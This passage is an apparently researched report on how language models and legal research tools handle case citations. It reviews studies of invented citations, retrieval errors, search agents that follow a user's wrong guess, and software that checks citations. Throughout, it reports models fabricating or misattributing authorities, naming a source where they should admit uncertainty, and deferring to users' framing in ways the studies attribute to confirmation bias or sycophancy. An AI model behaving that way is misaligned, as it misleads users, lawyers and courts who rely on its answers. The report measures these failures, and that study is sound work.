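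The reason the rate rose is less clear. Obscure cases are harder to recall, but obscurity alone cannot explain GPT-5.1's worse result. The newer models cite less famous decisions. The typical case in GPT-3.5's output had more than 500 later citations, while the median for the GPT-4o models fell as low as 105. Yet the GPT-4o models, which drew on the widest range of cases, included the release with the lowest rate of invention.

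The experiment covers eight default models from one company, all now out of date; Demir has already tested a GPT-6 model. It also does not count real cases that a model cites for the wrong point, so Liu and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on hallucination. Their results show that a newer model can be worse at this task than an older one, but they do not give the error rates of today's chatbots, particularly those that search the web before answering.

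In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested how much case law models can recall without search. They turned 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade into research questions and asked 21 models to list the authorities each court had cited. The score rises when a model names authorities the court cited and falls when it names others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.8 points out of 100. Size helped only a little. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 3.8 and the 8-billion version 1.5. SaulLM, a model trained specially on legal text, also scored 3.8.

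The test is harsh because a lawyer who answered the same questions with different but equally good cases would score zero. Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate" above 94 percent for 20 of the 21 models. This is the share of low-scoring answers in which the model named a specific authority instead of admitting uncertainty. It is easy to misread as a fabrication rate, but the named authority may be a real case that the court did not cite. The instructions also told the models to list cases directly, which did little to encourage them to express doubt.

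The scoring, most of which relied on another language model, also appears unreliable. A DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 53 at identifying the case behind an anonymous description, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42, even though such a small model is very unlikely to know more case law.

A follow-up experiment is relevant to the theory that models guess because guessing is rewarded. Chen and colleagues told three fairly small models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. The share of failed answers that still named an authority fell from 100 to 63 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90 to 70 percent for Qwen3-14B, but barely moved for Mistral-7B. None of the three became noticeably more accurate. Some of the guessing therefore seems to be a tendency that an instruction can reduce, but the instruction cannot supply a citation the model does not know.

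### Errors that remain after retrieval

Retrieval can supply the missing citation, but other errors remain. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools built on RAG, including some that vendors advertised as free of hallucination. Demir reports that the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. That is well below the 58 percent for general-purpose models, but the figures come from different studies, so the difference between them is not a precise measure of the benefit of retrieval.

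The tools did not necessarily invent cases at those rates, either. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, describes the errors in that study as "incorrect or misgrounded answers". It calls inventing cases the simplest kind of legal hallucination. A real citation can also fail because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, is out of date or does not support the claim.

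An error can survive, first, because the search fetches the wrong document or misses the right one. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) measured this and other mistakes using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state has a particular rule on unemployment insurance. The answer key came from the United States Department of Labor, whose lawyers spend more than six months compiling these rules. The study compared tools from Westlaw and Lexis with a standard RAG system and with STARA, a research system that some of the team had built.

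| System | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Standard RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, with a corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw AI found most of the rules, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI missed about seven rules in ten. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. Alabama has such a law and Alaska does not. Westlaw AI answered "yes" for both and cited unrelated sections of Alaska's code, while Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list. Someone who relied on Westlaw AI would cite real provisions for a rule that Alaska does not have, and someone who relied on Lexis+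 AI might tell a client in Alabama that no such law exists.

The comparison was not quite even. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the background from its questions. They also rechecked the answer key only where it disagreed with STARA, so some of the commercial tools' apparent errors may also be correct answers.

A system can also retrieve the right document and misread it. Afane and colleagues found that all the AI systems they tested sometimes confused related legal concepts or misinterpreted exceptions. A rule about recovering overpaid unemployment benefits looks much like one about recovering overpaid food stamps, and a model given both passages can still apply the wrong one.

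Superseded authority causes a different problem, because the source may be real and the quotation exact. New York legalised e-bikes in 2020, so a 2018 article that calls them illegal there is now wrong, although it was correct when it was published. Lawyers have also made this mistake without AI. Castel mentions a 1993 case in which a judge admonished a lawyer for failing to disclose that a higher court had vacated the only decision he relied on. A retrieval system will repeat the error unless its collection records later rulings and legislation and the system checks that record before it answers.

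Finally, what a model learned in training can override the document it has just retrieved. Suppose a system fetches Article 35 of the Montreal Convention for a passenger in New York. The article sets a two-year limit for suing, but the model's training data included many pages on New York injury claims that give the limit as three years. If the model writes "three years" and links to the treaty, the statement will be false even though the citation is genuine. In a somewhat reassuring result, Demir found that models choosing among possible holdings had learned much of the case law but did not rely on it, but choosing from a list leaves less room for this error than drafting a brief does.

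### How far better tools can go

STARA is the best evidence for the view that better models and retrieval will end fabrication. Unlike a standard RAG system, it records where each provision sits in the code and attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent sections needed to understand it. A language model then judges each candidate provision. This approach raised accuracy from 66 to 83 percent, and Afane and colleagues put the true figure at 92 percent because many of the apparent errors were gaps in the government's list. In a search for programmes that let unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits, STARA found five states that the Department of Labor's lawyers had missed.

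So a well-designed tool can beat a poor one by a wide margin and can find law that experts overlook. But STARA had an easier task than Schwartz did. Each question had a yes-or-no answer somewhere in a known set of statutes, and the system could search the relevant parts of the code. A lawyer who wants to know whether a bankruptcy suspends a treaty's time limit has to search an open-ended body of decisions, work out which ones count, and notice when there is nothing helpful.

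Models remain weak at that last step. In Demir's test from autumn 2026, the most cautious of six chat-style models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, picked a wrong holding 38 percent of the time when the correct one was missing from the list. The models ran on low reasoning settings and could not search, so the figure is not an error rate for a full research product. But it suggests that models still tend to offer something rather than nothing, as GPT-3.5 did.

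The output of specialised products still needs checking too. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Such episodes show that a tool's mistakes can reach a court, though not how often the tool fails.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why it is hard to be more definite about current products. Researchers publish evaluations of legal AI slowly while the tools change quickly, and the studies measure different things. In one study the paper reviews, law professors compared AI answers about contract law with answers from other professors and generally preferred the AI's. That counts in the technology's favour, but a reader can prefer an answer without opening its sources, so the result is weak evidence of reliability.

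On this evidence, the optimists are probably right about tools that take every citation from a well-kept collection and link to the document. Such tools should rarely send a user to a case that does not exist. The optimists' argument is weaker for general chatbots that may not search before they answer, since the rate of invention in ChatGPT's free models rose after 2024. It is weakest for unsupported citations, because both the Westlaw and Lexis tools made frequent mistakes about real statutes. A good next test would run Liu and colleagues' 92 drafting prompts on current products with search switched on, and count invented cases separately from real cases that do not support the claim.

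## Does the search follow the user's framing?

The search often follows the user's framing, though models differ widely. In a 2026 experiment, a wrong guess in the user's question made six of nine search agents less accurate, while the other three showed no measurable loss. Of the six, two usually failed to find the documents that contradicted the guess, one found them but often didn't open them, and three read them but still gave the wrong answer more often. The agents were looking for invented facts, not law, so the results apply to legal research only by analogy.

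### How a guess can steer research

Suppose the woman stopped at the park gate asks an agent, "I think my e-bike isn't a vehicle under the park rule. Can you check?" As with the earlier request for authority that e-bikes are vehicles, the agent may repeat her wording in its query, which can affect how the results are ranked. Even if a ruling against her appears in the results, the agent may open only the pages that seem to support her. If it does open the ruling, it may explain it away, perhaps by deciding that the ruling covers only older and faster bikes.

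She is more likely to notice the problem if it happens after the search. An agent that read the ruling and dismissed it may mention it, and she can then judge the agent's reasons herself. If the agent never found the ruling, nothing in the answer will show that it is missing.

People often suggest an answer in their question without meaning to. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, illustrate this with questions about the flavour enhancer MSG. One asks which health risks science has proven MSG to cause, another asks which studies confirm that it is safe, and a neutral version asks what current evidence shows about small doses. They report that rewording factual questions in such ways substantially changed how often models answered correctly. They add that a one-sided answer is fine when the user wants only one side. A lawyer drafting a brief often wants a one-sided answer,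 but she also needs to know what her opponent will cite.

### A wrong guess in the question

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 documents each to find out where a guess causes errors. Because the names and events were invented, the models could not answer from memory. One question asked who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three first-hand records from the time named the correct author, and three later accounts named someone else, so each name had the same number of sources but the correct one had better evidence.

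An agent could search by keyword, which returned up to three results with short snippets, and open documents to read them in full. It could take up to eight actions before it had to answer. In the control condition, the user only asked the question. In the main test, the user also suggested the wrong author: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" This framing is mild because the user admits doubt and asks for a check.

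Xiao and Yu ran ten models on 200 of these worlds each. They excluded Claude Fable 5 from this comparison because it returned so many empty answers, 63 without the guess and 31 with it. The table shows the effect of the wrong guess on the other nine models in percentage points. Counter-evidence here means a document that names the correct author.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in trials that found counter-evidence | Drop in trials that opened it | Main point of failure |
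|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Searching |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Searching |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Opening |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | After opening |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | After opening |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | After opening |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | No loss detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | No loss detected |
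| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | No loss detected |

The two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, went wrong during the search. Luna found at least one document for the correct author in 76 percent of trials without a guess, but in only 20.5 percent of trials with the wrong guess. The share of its queries that included the suggested name rose from 14 percent without a guess to 79 percent with the wrong one, and Sol's share rose from 15 to 68 percent. In the 66 wrong-guess trials where Sol opened a document that named the correct author, it never ended with the suggested name. This suggests that Sol mainly lacked the right documents, although those 66 trials may have been easier than the rest.

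Xiao and Yu cannot tell whether Luna and Sol were looking for support or merely reusing the user's words. A keyword search for "Maren Corvane" brings up documents about Maren Corvane for either reason. The user gets the same one-sided results, but an engineer would want to know the cause, because a better search engine might fix the problem if Luna and Sol were only reusing the user's words, but not if they were looking for support.

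Alibaba's Qwen3-Next still found counter-evidence in 66 percent of trials with the guess, compared with 75.5 percent without it. But when it found counter-evidence, it opened it only 39 percent of the time, down from 77 percent without the guess.

GLM-5, Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly did read the counter-evidence, so a log of the documents they opened would look balanced. But in trials where GLM-5 had opened a document naming the correct author, it ended with the wrong name 1 percent of the time without the guess and 25 percent with it. For Haiku the figure rose from 5 to 18 percent, and for MiniMax from 23 to 45 percent.

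For the larger Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the data make a change of more than five points in either direction unlikely. Opus 5 used the suggested name more often, in 29 percent of its queries instead of 16 percent, but it found the counter-evidence just as often. Repeating the user's words therefore does not necessarily do harm, presumably as long as the agent also runs other searches.

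Even when the user offered no guess, every model failed to find counter-evidence in 20 to 25 percent of trials, so a neutral question does not guarantee balanced results.

A correct guess from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna. Luna's accuracy was 74 points higher when the user guessed right than when the user guessed wrong. When such an agent confirms a user's guess, the user learns very little about whether the guess is correct.

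The cause could be confirmation bias, a tendency to look for and favour support for the hypothesis being considered, or deference to the user. In another condition, Xiao and Yu asked each agent to state its own guess before searching, and accuracy changed by between −6 and +9.5 points. The only statistically clear change was an improvement, for GLM-5. This is weak evidence for deference, but the agents' own guesses differed from the user's in content and were sometimes right, so the comparison does not establish which explanation is correct. Xiao and Yu say their results fit confirmation bias, trust in the user, or sycophancy, a habit of telling people what they seem to want to hear.

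The set-up was also much simpler than real research. The typical document was 17 or 18 words long and stated its answer outright, whereas a court judgment can run to thousands of words and contain support for both sides. Keyword search probably exaggerated the effect of repeating a name. A search engine that matches by meaning might do better, or it might favour documents that agree with the query. The experiment cannot show which. Xiao and Yu also tested instructions meant to counter the effect, with mixed results.

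### The first result and the first path

The agents that resisted the user's guess were still swayed by the order of the search results. In a second experiment, Xiao and Yu asked questions such as who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. The first page of results always held the same three documents: one naming the wrong director, one naming the right director, and one about something else. Only the order of the two documents naming a director changed. Each agent had three actions, enough to search once and open both of them.

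When the wrong document was on top, nine of the ten models gave the wrong name more often. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax. It was 26 points for Opus 5, 16.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 15 for Sonnet 5. Too many of Fable 5's answers were missing to determine even the direction of the effect.

Opus 5 seems to have stopped reading too soon. When the wrong document came first, it opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong name in those 58 trials, but it did in 43 percent of the others. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong name in 66 percent of them, so more reading would not have fixed the problem. GLM-5's increase was small partly because it declined to choose in 89 percent of trials, which is a reasonable response to two documents that contradict each other.

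The effect of order nearly disappeared when Xiao and Yu removed the search tool and gave the models the full text of the relevant documents. Nine of the ten models showed no detectable difference, and the tenth, Qwen3-Next, showed a difference of 7.5 points. This task was also easier, because the models did not have to decide which documents to open. But the contrast suggests that order matters mostly because it affects what an agent reads.

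In legal research, therefore, an agent that would ignore the user's opinion is only partly protected from the user's influence. The user's words can affect the ranking of search results through the query, and the ranking can then influence the agent.

Earlier searches can also keep an agent on one line of inquiry. In a third experiment, agents started with ten searches already in their history. In some trials those searches had followed a dead end, and in others they had covered irrelevant documents of about the same length. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the agent ever switched to the line of search that led to the answer. Qwen3-Next switched in 87 percent of trials after the irrelevant searches and in 23.5 percent after the dead end. Seven other models also switched less often after the dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax was unaffected. In a related test, it made no detectable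 difference whether the notes described the work as the agent's own or as another assistant's.

Xiao and Yu wrote those histories themselves, so the experiment does not show how often agents get stuck because of their own earlier searches. But it suggests how a guess could keep shaping the search after the first query. If the woman's agent spends ten searches on pages about e-bike exemptions, it may be slower to look up the city's definition of "vehicle".

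### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

A model can neglect counter-evidence even when nobody has suggested an answer. People do this too, as the psychologist Peter Wason showed in a classic 1960 experiment. He gave volunteers the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the hidden rule behind them. They could propose other sets of three and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and proposes 8-10-12 hears "yes" and learns almost nothing. Proposing 1-2-3 would reveal the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

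Only 6 of Wason's 29 volunteers got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their own guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the game for eleven model set-ups, some of which were the same model with step-by-step reasoning on or off. Each played 80 games of up to 45 rounds, with various hidden rules. All of them proposed more sets that fitted their guess than sets that broke it, and the ratio of breaking to fitting sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6 percent for the small Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that more often proposed sets that broke their guess tended to do better.

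Willingness to test against a guess did not fully explain success, however. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33 to 41 percent while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried instructions psychologists had developed for people, such as telling the player to propose a set opposite to the last one in some respect. These raised average success from 42 to 56 percent across the six set-ups with reasoning. Without reasoning the results were less reliable, and one instruction cut Qwen3-32B's success from 33 to 10 percent.

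One-sided testing was harmful in this experiment, while Xiao and Yu found little harm when agents started from their own guess. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In Wason's game, a player sees only the results of the tests it thinks of, but a search for the author of a book can turn up rival names even if the agent isn't looking for them. Legal research can resemble either task. A search for "e-bike park rule" might well return rulings on both sides, but an agent probably won't find a general definitions section unless it thinks to look for one.

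Jhaveri and colleagues also relay an important objection to Wason's reading of his results. A test that a person expects to succeed can still fail and refute the guess. Similarly, a search for decisions that treat e-bikes as vehicles may return a decision that refuses to do so. A query that follows the user's guess therefore doesn't prove bias. Bias depends on whether the refusal appears in the results and whether the agent gives it proper weight.

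### Opinions, instructions and documents

Legal researchers usually give a search tool an instruction, such as "find authority that e-bikes are vehicles", rather than tell it what they believe. Instructions appear to have a stronger effect than stated beliefs. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and put each prompt to six models ten times. Some prompts stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. Others also told the model to focus on reasons and evidence for or against the belief. Every prompt was paired with one framed the opposite way, so a model that ignored the framing would have agreed with it about half the time.

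When the prompt only stated a belief, the models went along with it in 47 to 57 percent of answers, close to the rate expected if the belief had no effect. When the prompt told them which side to argue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 59 percent of answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84 percent. Longer reasoning made no real difference in the models that had that setting.

The models also followed the instruction on factual questions. When asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, they followed it 75 percent of the time. Some explanations cited curved surfaces, where the angles add up to something else. That is true, but it concerns a different geometry, much like a real definition taken from the wrong statute. However, the prompts required a yes or a no, which left little room for the balanced answer a user might get in ordinary conversation.

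These models did not search, so the experiment shows only how an instruction affects the answer. It suggests that telling a model to argue one side, as the lawyer in *Mata* told ChatGPT to do, is riskier than mentioning your own view in passing.

It is harder to explain why a stated belief mattered so little here when it lowered the scores of Luna and Sol by more than 40 points. The models were different, but the topics probably matter too. A model's training data includes a great deal about gravity and abortion but nothing about the author of a fictional book, so the user's guess about that author is one of the few clues the model has. An obscure city ordinance is closer to the fictional book in this respect.

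*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on the documents themselves. The study used 49 medical questions with known answers, 22 about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments. Each question was asked neutrally, with wording that leaned towards the truth, and with wording that leaned away from it. For example, Dupixent does treat eczema, so a question leaned towards the truth if the user had heard this from a doctor, and away from it if the user had heard it but didn't believe it.

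The researchers chose the documents and gave them to the model, so the wording could not affect the search. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 was right on the 27 general questions.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Question leans towards the truth | Neutral question | Question leans away from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| One accurate document | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
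| One misleading document | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

The choice of document affected GPT-4.1's accuracy far more than the wording of the question. With no document to read, the model answered 24 of the 27 neutral questions correctly but only 18 of those that leaned toward the wrong answer. One accurate document nearly closed that gap. Replacing it with a misleading one lowered accuracy by about 60 points, even when the question was neutral.

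This makes the failures of Luna and Sol more worrying than those of a model that is only a little too agreeable. Good documents can largely correct for the user's wording when it only affects how a model reads, but the model may never see those documents if the wording decides which ones it retrieves. Amirshahi and colleagues also found, with larger sets of passages, that GPT-4.1 was nearly always right when eight of ten were accurate, however the user phrased the question.

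They also gave GPT-4.1 one accurate and one misleading document together and found that the order made little difference. This agrees with Xiao and Yu's result for models that received all the evidence at once.

Amirshahi and colleagues say that the three kinds of question ranked the same across models and datasets, but their figures include exceptions. On the COVID-19 questions, for example, GPT-5 with an accurate document was right more often when the question leaned away from the truth (95.8 percent) than when it leaned towards it (86 percent). The study also used a fixed template for each kind of framing, so part of the effect may come from particular phrases in the templates, such as the mention of a doctor.

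### Question wording and legal meaning

After an agent opens a source, it still has to decide what the words mean, and its decision can change with the form of the question. In their insurance experiment, Purushothama and colleagues asked about each claim using nine forms of the question. A model gave the same verdict across all nine in only 9 of 2,070 cases.

Some of the wording changes were small. Llama-70B, an openly available model, was asked whether it agreed that the customer "is covered" and, for the same claims, whether it agreed that the customer "is not covered". The share of claims it treated as covered differed by 44 percentage points between the two questions, and by 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions. Other models were consistent because they did not distinguish between claims. Three of them gave the same answer to all 138 claims when asked the simplest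 form of the question.

These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they would in practice. Several of the nine forms contained negations that people also find confusing, such as asking whether the model disagrees that the customer is not covered. Even without the four most troublesome forms, though, the models were unanimous on only a third of the items. The models tested also included small ones and some that had not been trained to answer questions. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine forms for about half of the claims. Newer models may well be more consistent.

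Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with the answers of more than 1,300 people. GPT-4 came closest. It matched the majority view on 83 percent of the claims after the researchers tuned the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" to the human answers. Answering "covered" every time would have matched the majority on 61 percent.

GPT-4 got one insurance claim badly wrong. A sculptor had filled her bathtub with paint to dip her work in, and the tub cracked. The paint ran through the floor and damaged the walls. Her policy covered "escape of water", which it defined as damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The question had asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", which a bathtub certainly is. That wording may have led GPT-4 to overlook that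 paint is not water, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

A search agent makes judgments like this about every document it opens, and the user's request helps determine which question it answers. An inconsistent model could count the same ruling for opposite sides depending on whether the question is "Does this ruling support the view that e-bikes are vehicles?" or "Does this ruling leave room for e-bikes?"

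Neither experiment measures how often a legal research tool omits adverse authority because of the user's wording, since Purushothama and colleagues' models did not search and Xiao and Yu's agents did not research law. Law may be harder than the fictional worlds because its sources are longer and the decision that hurts the user's case may depend on a different word from the one in the query. But law has an advantage those worlds lacked, because judges usually describe the argument they are rejecting and cite the precedents against their own conclusion. An agent that reads a favourable decision to the end will therefore often find the other side's authorities there.

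## Can sources be verified by machine?

Software can reliably check whether a published American court decision exists under a given name and reference. It is less reliable at checking whether the decision supports the statement it is cited for, which requires reading the decision. The best AI agents now catch most planted errors of both kinds, but they also flag correct citations, and in an ordinary brief most of their flags could be false alarms.

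### Six checks on one citation

Liu and colleagues describe an agent checking a citation in a real appellate brief. The brief argued that an early appeal would not "swallow the final judgment rule" or impose significant "institutional costs". It cited pages 608 and 609 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, looked up page 608 and found nothing, presumably because the database files decisions under their first page. It then found the case under page 599, where *Mohawk* begins, and confirmed both quotations in the opinion, but the free copy had no page numbers. After 28 steps it still could not confirm the page, so it left that point open and did not call it an error.

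A full check of a citation has six parts, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Check | What the checker needs | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A complete collection of decisions | Lookup |
| The name and reference belong to the same case | The database's record of the case | Lookup and comparison |
| The page is right | A copy with the official page numbers | Reading, or a text search if there is a quotation |
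| The quotation is exact | The full text | Text search |
| The source supports the statement | The full text | Reading |
| The source is still good law | A record of later decisions and statutes | Lookup, then reading |

The second check would have exposed *Petersen v. Iran Air*, the invented case in *Mata* that carried the reference of a real decision.

### What a lookup can settle

Free Law Project (2024), the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, launched a free lookup tool in April 2024 to combat invented citations. The tool covered nearly ten million citations at launch and now covers about 18 million. According to the tool's documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, a user can paste in about 50 pages of text. The software finds the case references and looks each one up without using a language model.

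Each reference gets one of four main results. It may match a decision, name a series of law reports that does not exist (as "33 Umbrella 422" does), have a valid form but match nothing in the collection, or be ambiguous. For example, "1 H. 150" fits one case in an old set of Ohio reports and another in the Hawaii Reports.

That last result is hard to interpret because the case may be invented or just missing from the collection. The same problem arises outside law. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked references with titles, authors and venues, like those of academic papers. On a sample labelled by hand, its automatic lookup agreed with the labels only 46 percent of the time, partly because it could not distinguish a non-existent work from one missing from the sources it searched. The study therefore used a language model with web search to recheck the 31,980 citations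 that the lookup had classified as fabricated or unverifiable.

Lookup tools also skip many kinds of legal source. Free Law Project's tool does not look up statutes or law journals, and LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) reports the same limit in a commercial checker. Neither tool would have checked any of the four sources in the first e-bike answer, which cited only laws and a news article.

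### Agents that hunt for errors

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts to test all the checks except the last. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They changed some citations to point to law reports that do not exist, and in others they combined the name of one real case with the reference of another. In the rest, they changed the page number, replaced a word or two of a quotation with synonyms, or changed what the brief said the court had held. The other 300 texts were the model-written holdings they had already compared with Westlaw. In all, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations were false.

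An agent could query CourtListener, search the web, open a decision and search inside it, taking up to 30 steps for each text. After every step, it updated a written list of what it had confirmed and what was unresolved. Liu and colleagues also tested Anthropic's commercial agent Claude Code, which ran the Opus 4.8 model with its own software and had access to CourtListener.

The table shows results on the 390 texts held back for testing. Recall is the share of false passages that a system flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

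| Measure | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Recall, mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Recall, wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Recall, altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Recall, misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
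| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

The GPT-5 agent found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. About three in four of Claude Code's flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Tools clearly helped GPT-5. Without them, it caught only 58.2 percent of the errors, and its precision was slightly lower.

The agents' perfect scores on non-existent citations probably overstate how well they detect invented cases. Liu and colleagues made those citations by naming law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so that no real case could match by accident. Chatbots tend to invent cases in real law reports, and a checker then has to decide whether a missing case is invented or just absent from the database.

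Full briefs would also be harder than these excerpts. The typical excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. Even on the excerpts, the GPT-5 agent ran out of steps in 29.5 percent of its runs, often because it repeated a failed search. But the agents also noticed more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers made. One brief, for example, gave the volume number as 216 when the case is in volume 276.

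### Gaps in the free collections

Some of the false alarms came from missing data. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from the real briefs, and about 10 percent of them (2,854) had no match in CourtListener. Most of those used identifiers that Westlaw or Lexis assigns to decisions in its own collection.

The test texts contained 132 such citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them as false, the GPT-5 agent 25 percent and Claude Code about 11 percent. The weaker models seem to have treated a missing record as proof that a citation was invented. The GPT-5 agent confirmed 40 of the citations from other sources and left 33 undecided.

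These workarounds are less reliable than a lookup. In one run the GPT-5 agent could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* on CourtListener, so it searched the web, found a federal court document that quoted the citation, and correctly accepted the case as real. But Judge Failla had criticised a lawyer for relying on this method, and it becomes riskier as invented cases spread into genuine documents. Claude Code instead searched for the text of the missing decision, which can confirm what the case says but not that its Westlaw or Lexis number is correct.

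About one in five of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the poor results for wrong pages. A checker built on Westlaw or Lexis would avoid much of this problem, but many people who represent themselves cannot afford one.

A failed search is more informative when the free collection is more complete. If CanLII has no record of a 2015 Canadian judgment, that is strong evidence that the judgment doesn't exist. A failed search of CourtListener is weaker evidence, especially for an obscure decision.

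Free access in the United States is improving. In *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's Full Functionality*, O'Diah (2026) announced that assistants can now search CourtListener and verify citations in it through a free account. Free Law Project is also scanning printed law reports to complete its collection. O'Diah calls answers built on verified data "categorically different" from those of a model alone. However, that is the organisation's judgment of its own product, and Claude Code missed more than a third of the errors in the benchmark even with access to CourtListener.

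### How many flags are real in an ordinary brief

A checker's precision depends on how many citations are false in the first place. If *p* is the share of citations that are false, *r* is the checker's recall and *f* is the share of correct citations that it flags, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the benchmark, *p* was about 25 percent. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft legal documents, about 7 percent of its citations were invented. The table applies both shares to a hypothetical 1,000 citations.

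| Checker and setting | False citations | Caught | Correct citations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent, benchmark | 246 | 208 | 301 | 41% |
| GPT-5 agent, GPT-5.1 drafts | 66 | 55 | 373 | 13% |
| Claude Code, benchmark | 246 | 155 | 49 | 76% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.1 drafts | 66 | 41 | 60 | 41% |

When fewer citations are false, the GPT-5 agent's precision falls from 41 to 13 percent, so about seven of every eight flags would be false alarms. Claude Code's precision falls from 76 to 41 percent.

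The calculation assumes that each flag concerns one citation, that the test texts had the same share of false citations as the whole benchmark, and that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both settings. The last assumption is doubtful, because the 7 percent covers only non-existent cases and mismatched names, which are the easiest errors to catch. But even if the GPT-5 agent caught all 66, its precision would be only 15 percent.

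A much simpler program might do as well on these errors by looking up every citation, comparing the names, and flagging every citation that was missing or mismatched. If CourtListener lacked 10 percent of the real cases, as it did for the appellate briefs, the program would flag about 95 correct citations along with the 66 false ones. Its precision would also be about 41 percent, provided the name comparison made no mistakes.

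False alarms matter more to a clerk who screens many filings than to a lawyer who has to read every cited case anyway and can use the flags to decide where to start. The GPT-5 agent would flag about 430 of every 1,000 citations for the clerk to check. Claude Code would flag about 100, but a clerk who checked only those would miss 25 of the 66 false citations.

### Shared topic and actual support

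A lookup cannot detect when a lawyer cites a real case for the wrong point, and such errors are common. Demir reports that Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters in October 2026, and that in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model set-ups on this kind of error. He used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, and gave each model the passage and the text of the cited page or case. Some citations were correct. In others he substituted a different case, or kept the case and changed only the page. The models flagged 93 to 100 percent of the substitutions from an unrelated document. When only the page was wrong, they flagged 37 to 61 percent of the errors in opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. Missing data cannot explain this result, because Verma supplied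 the text of the page.

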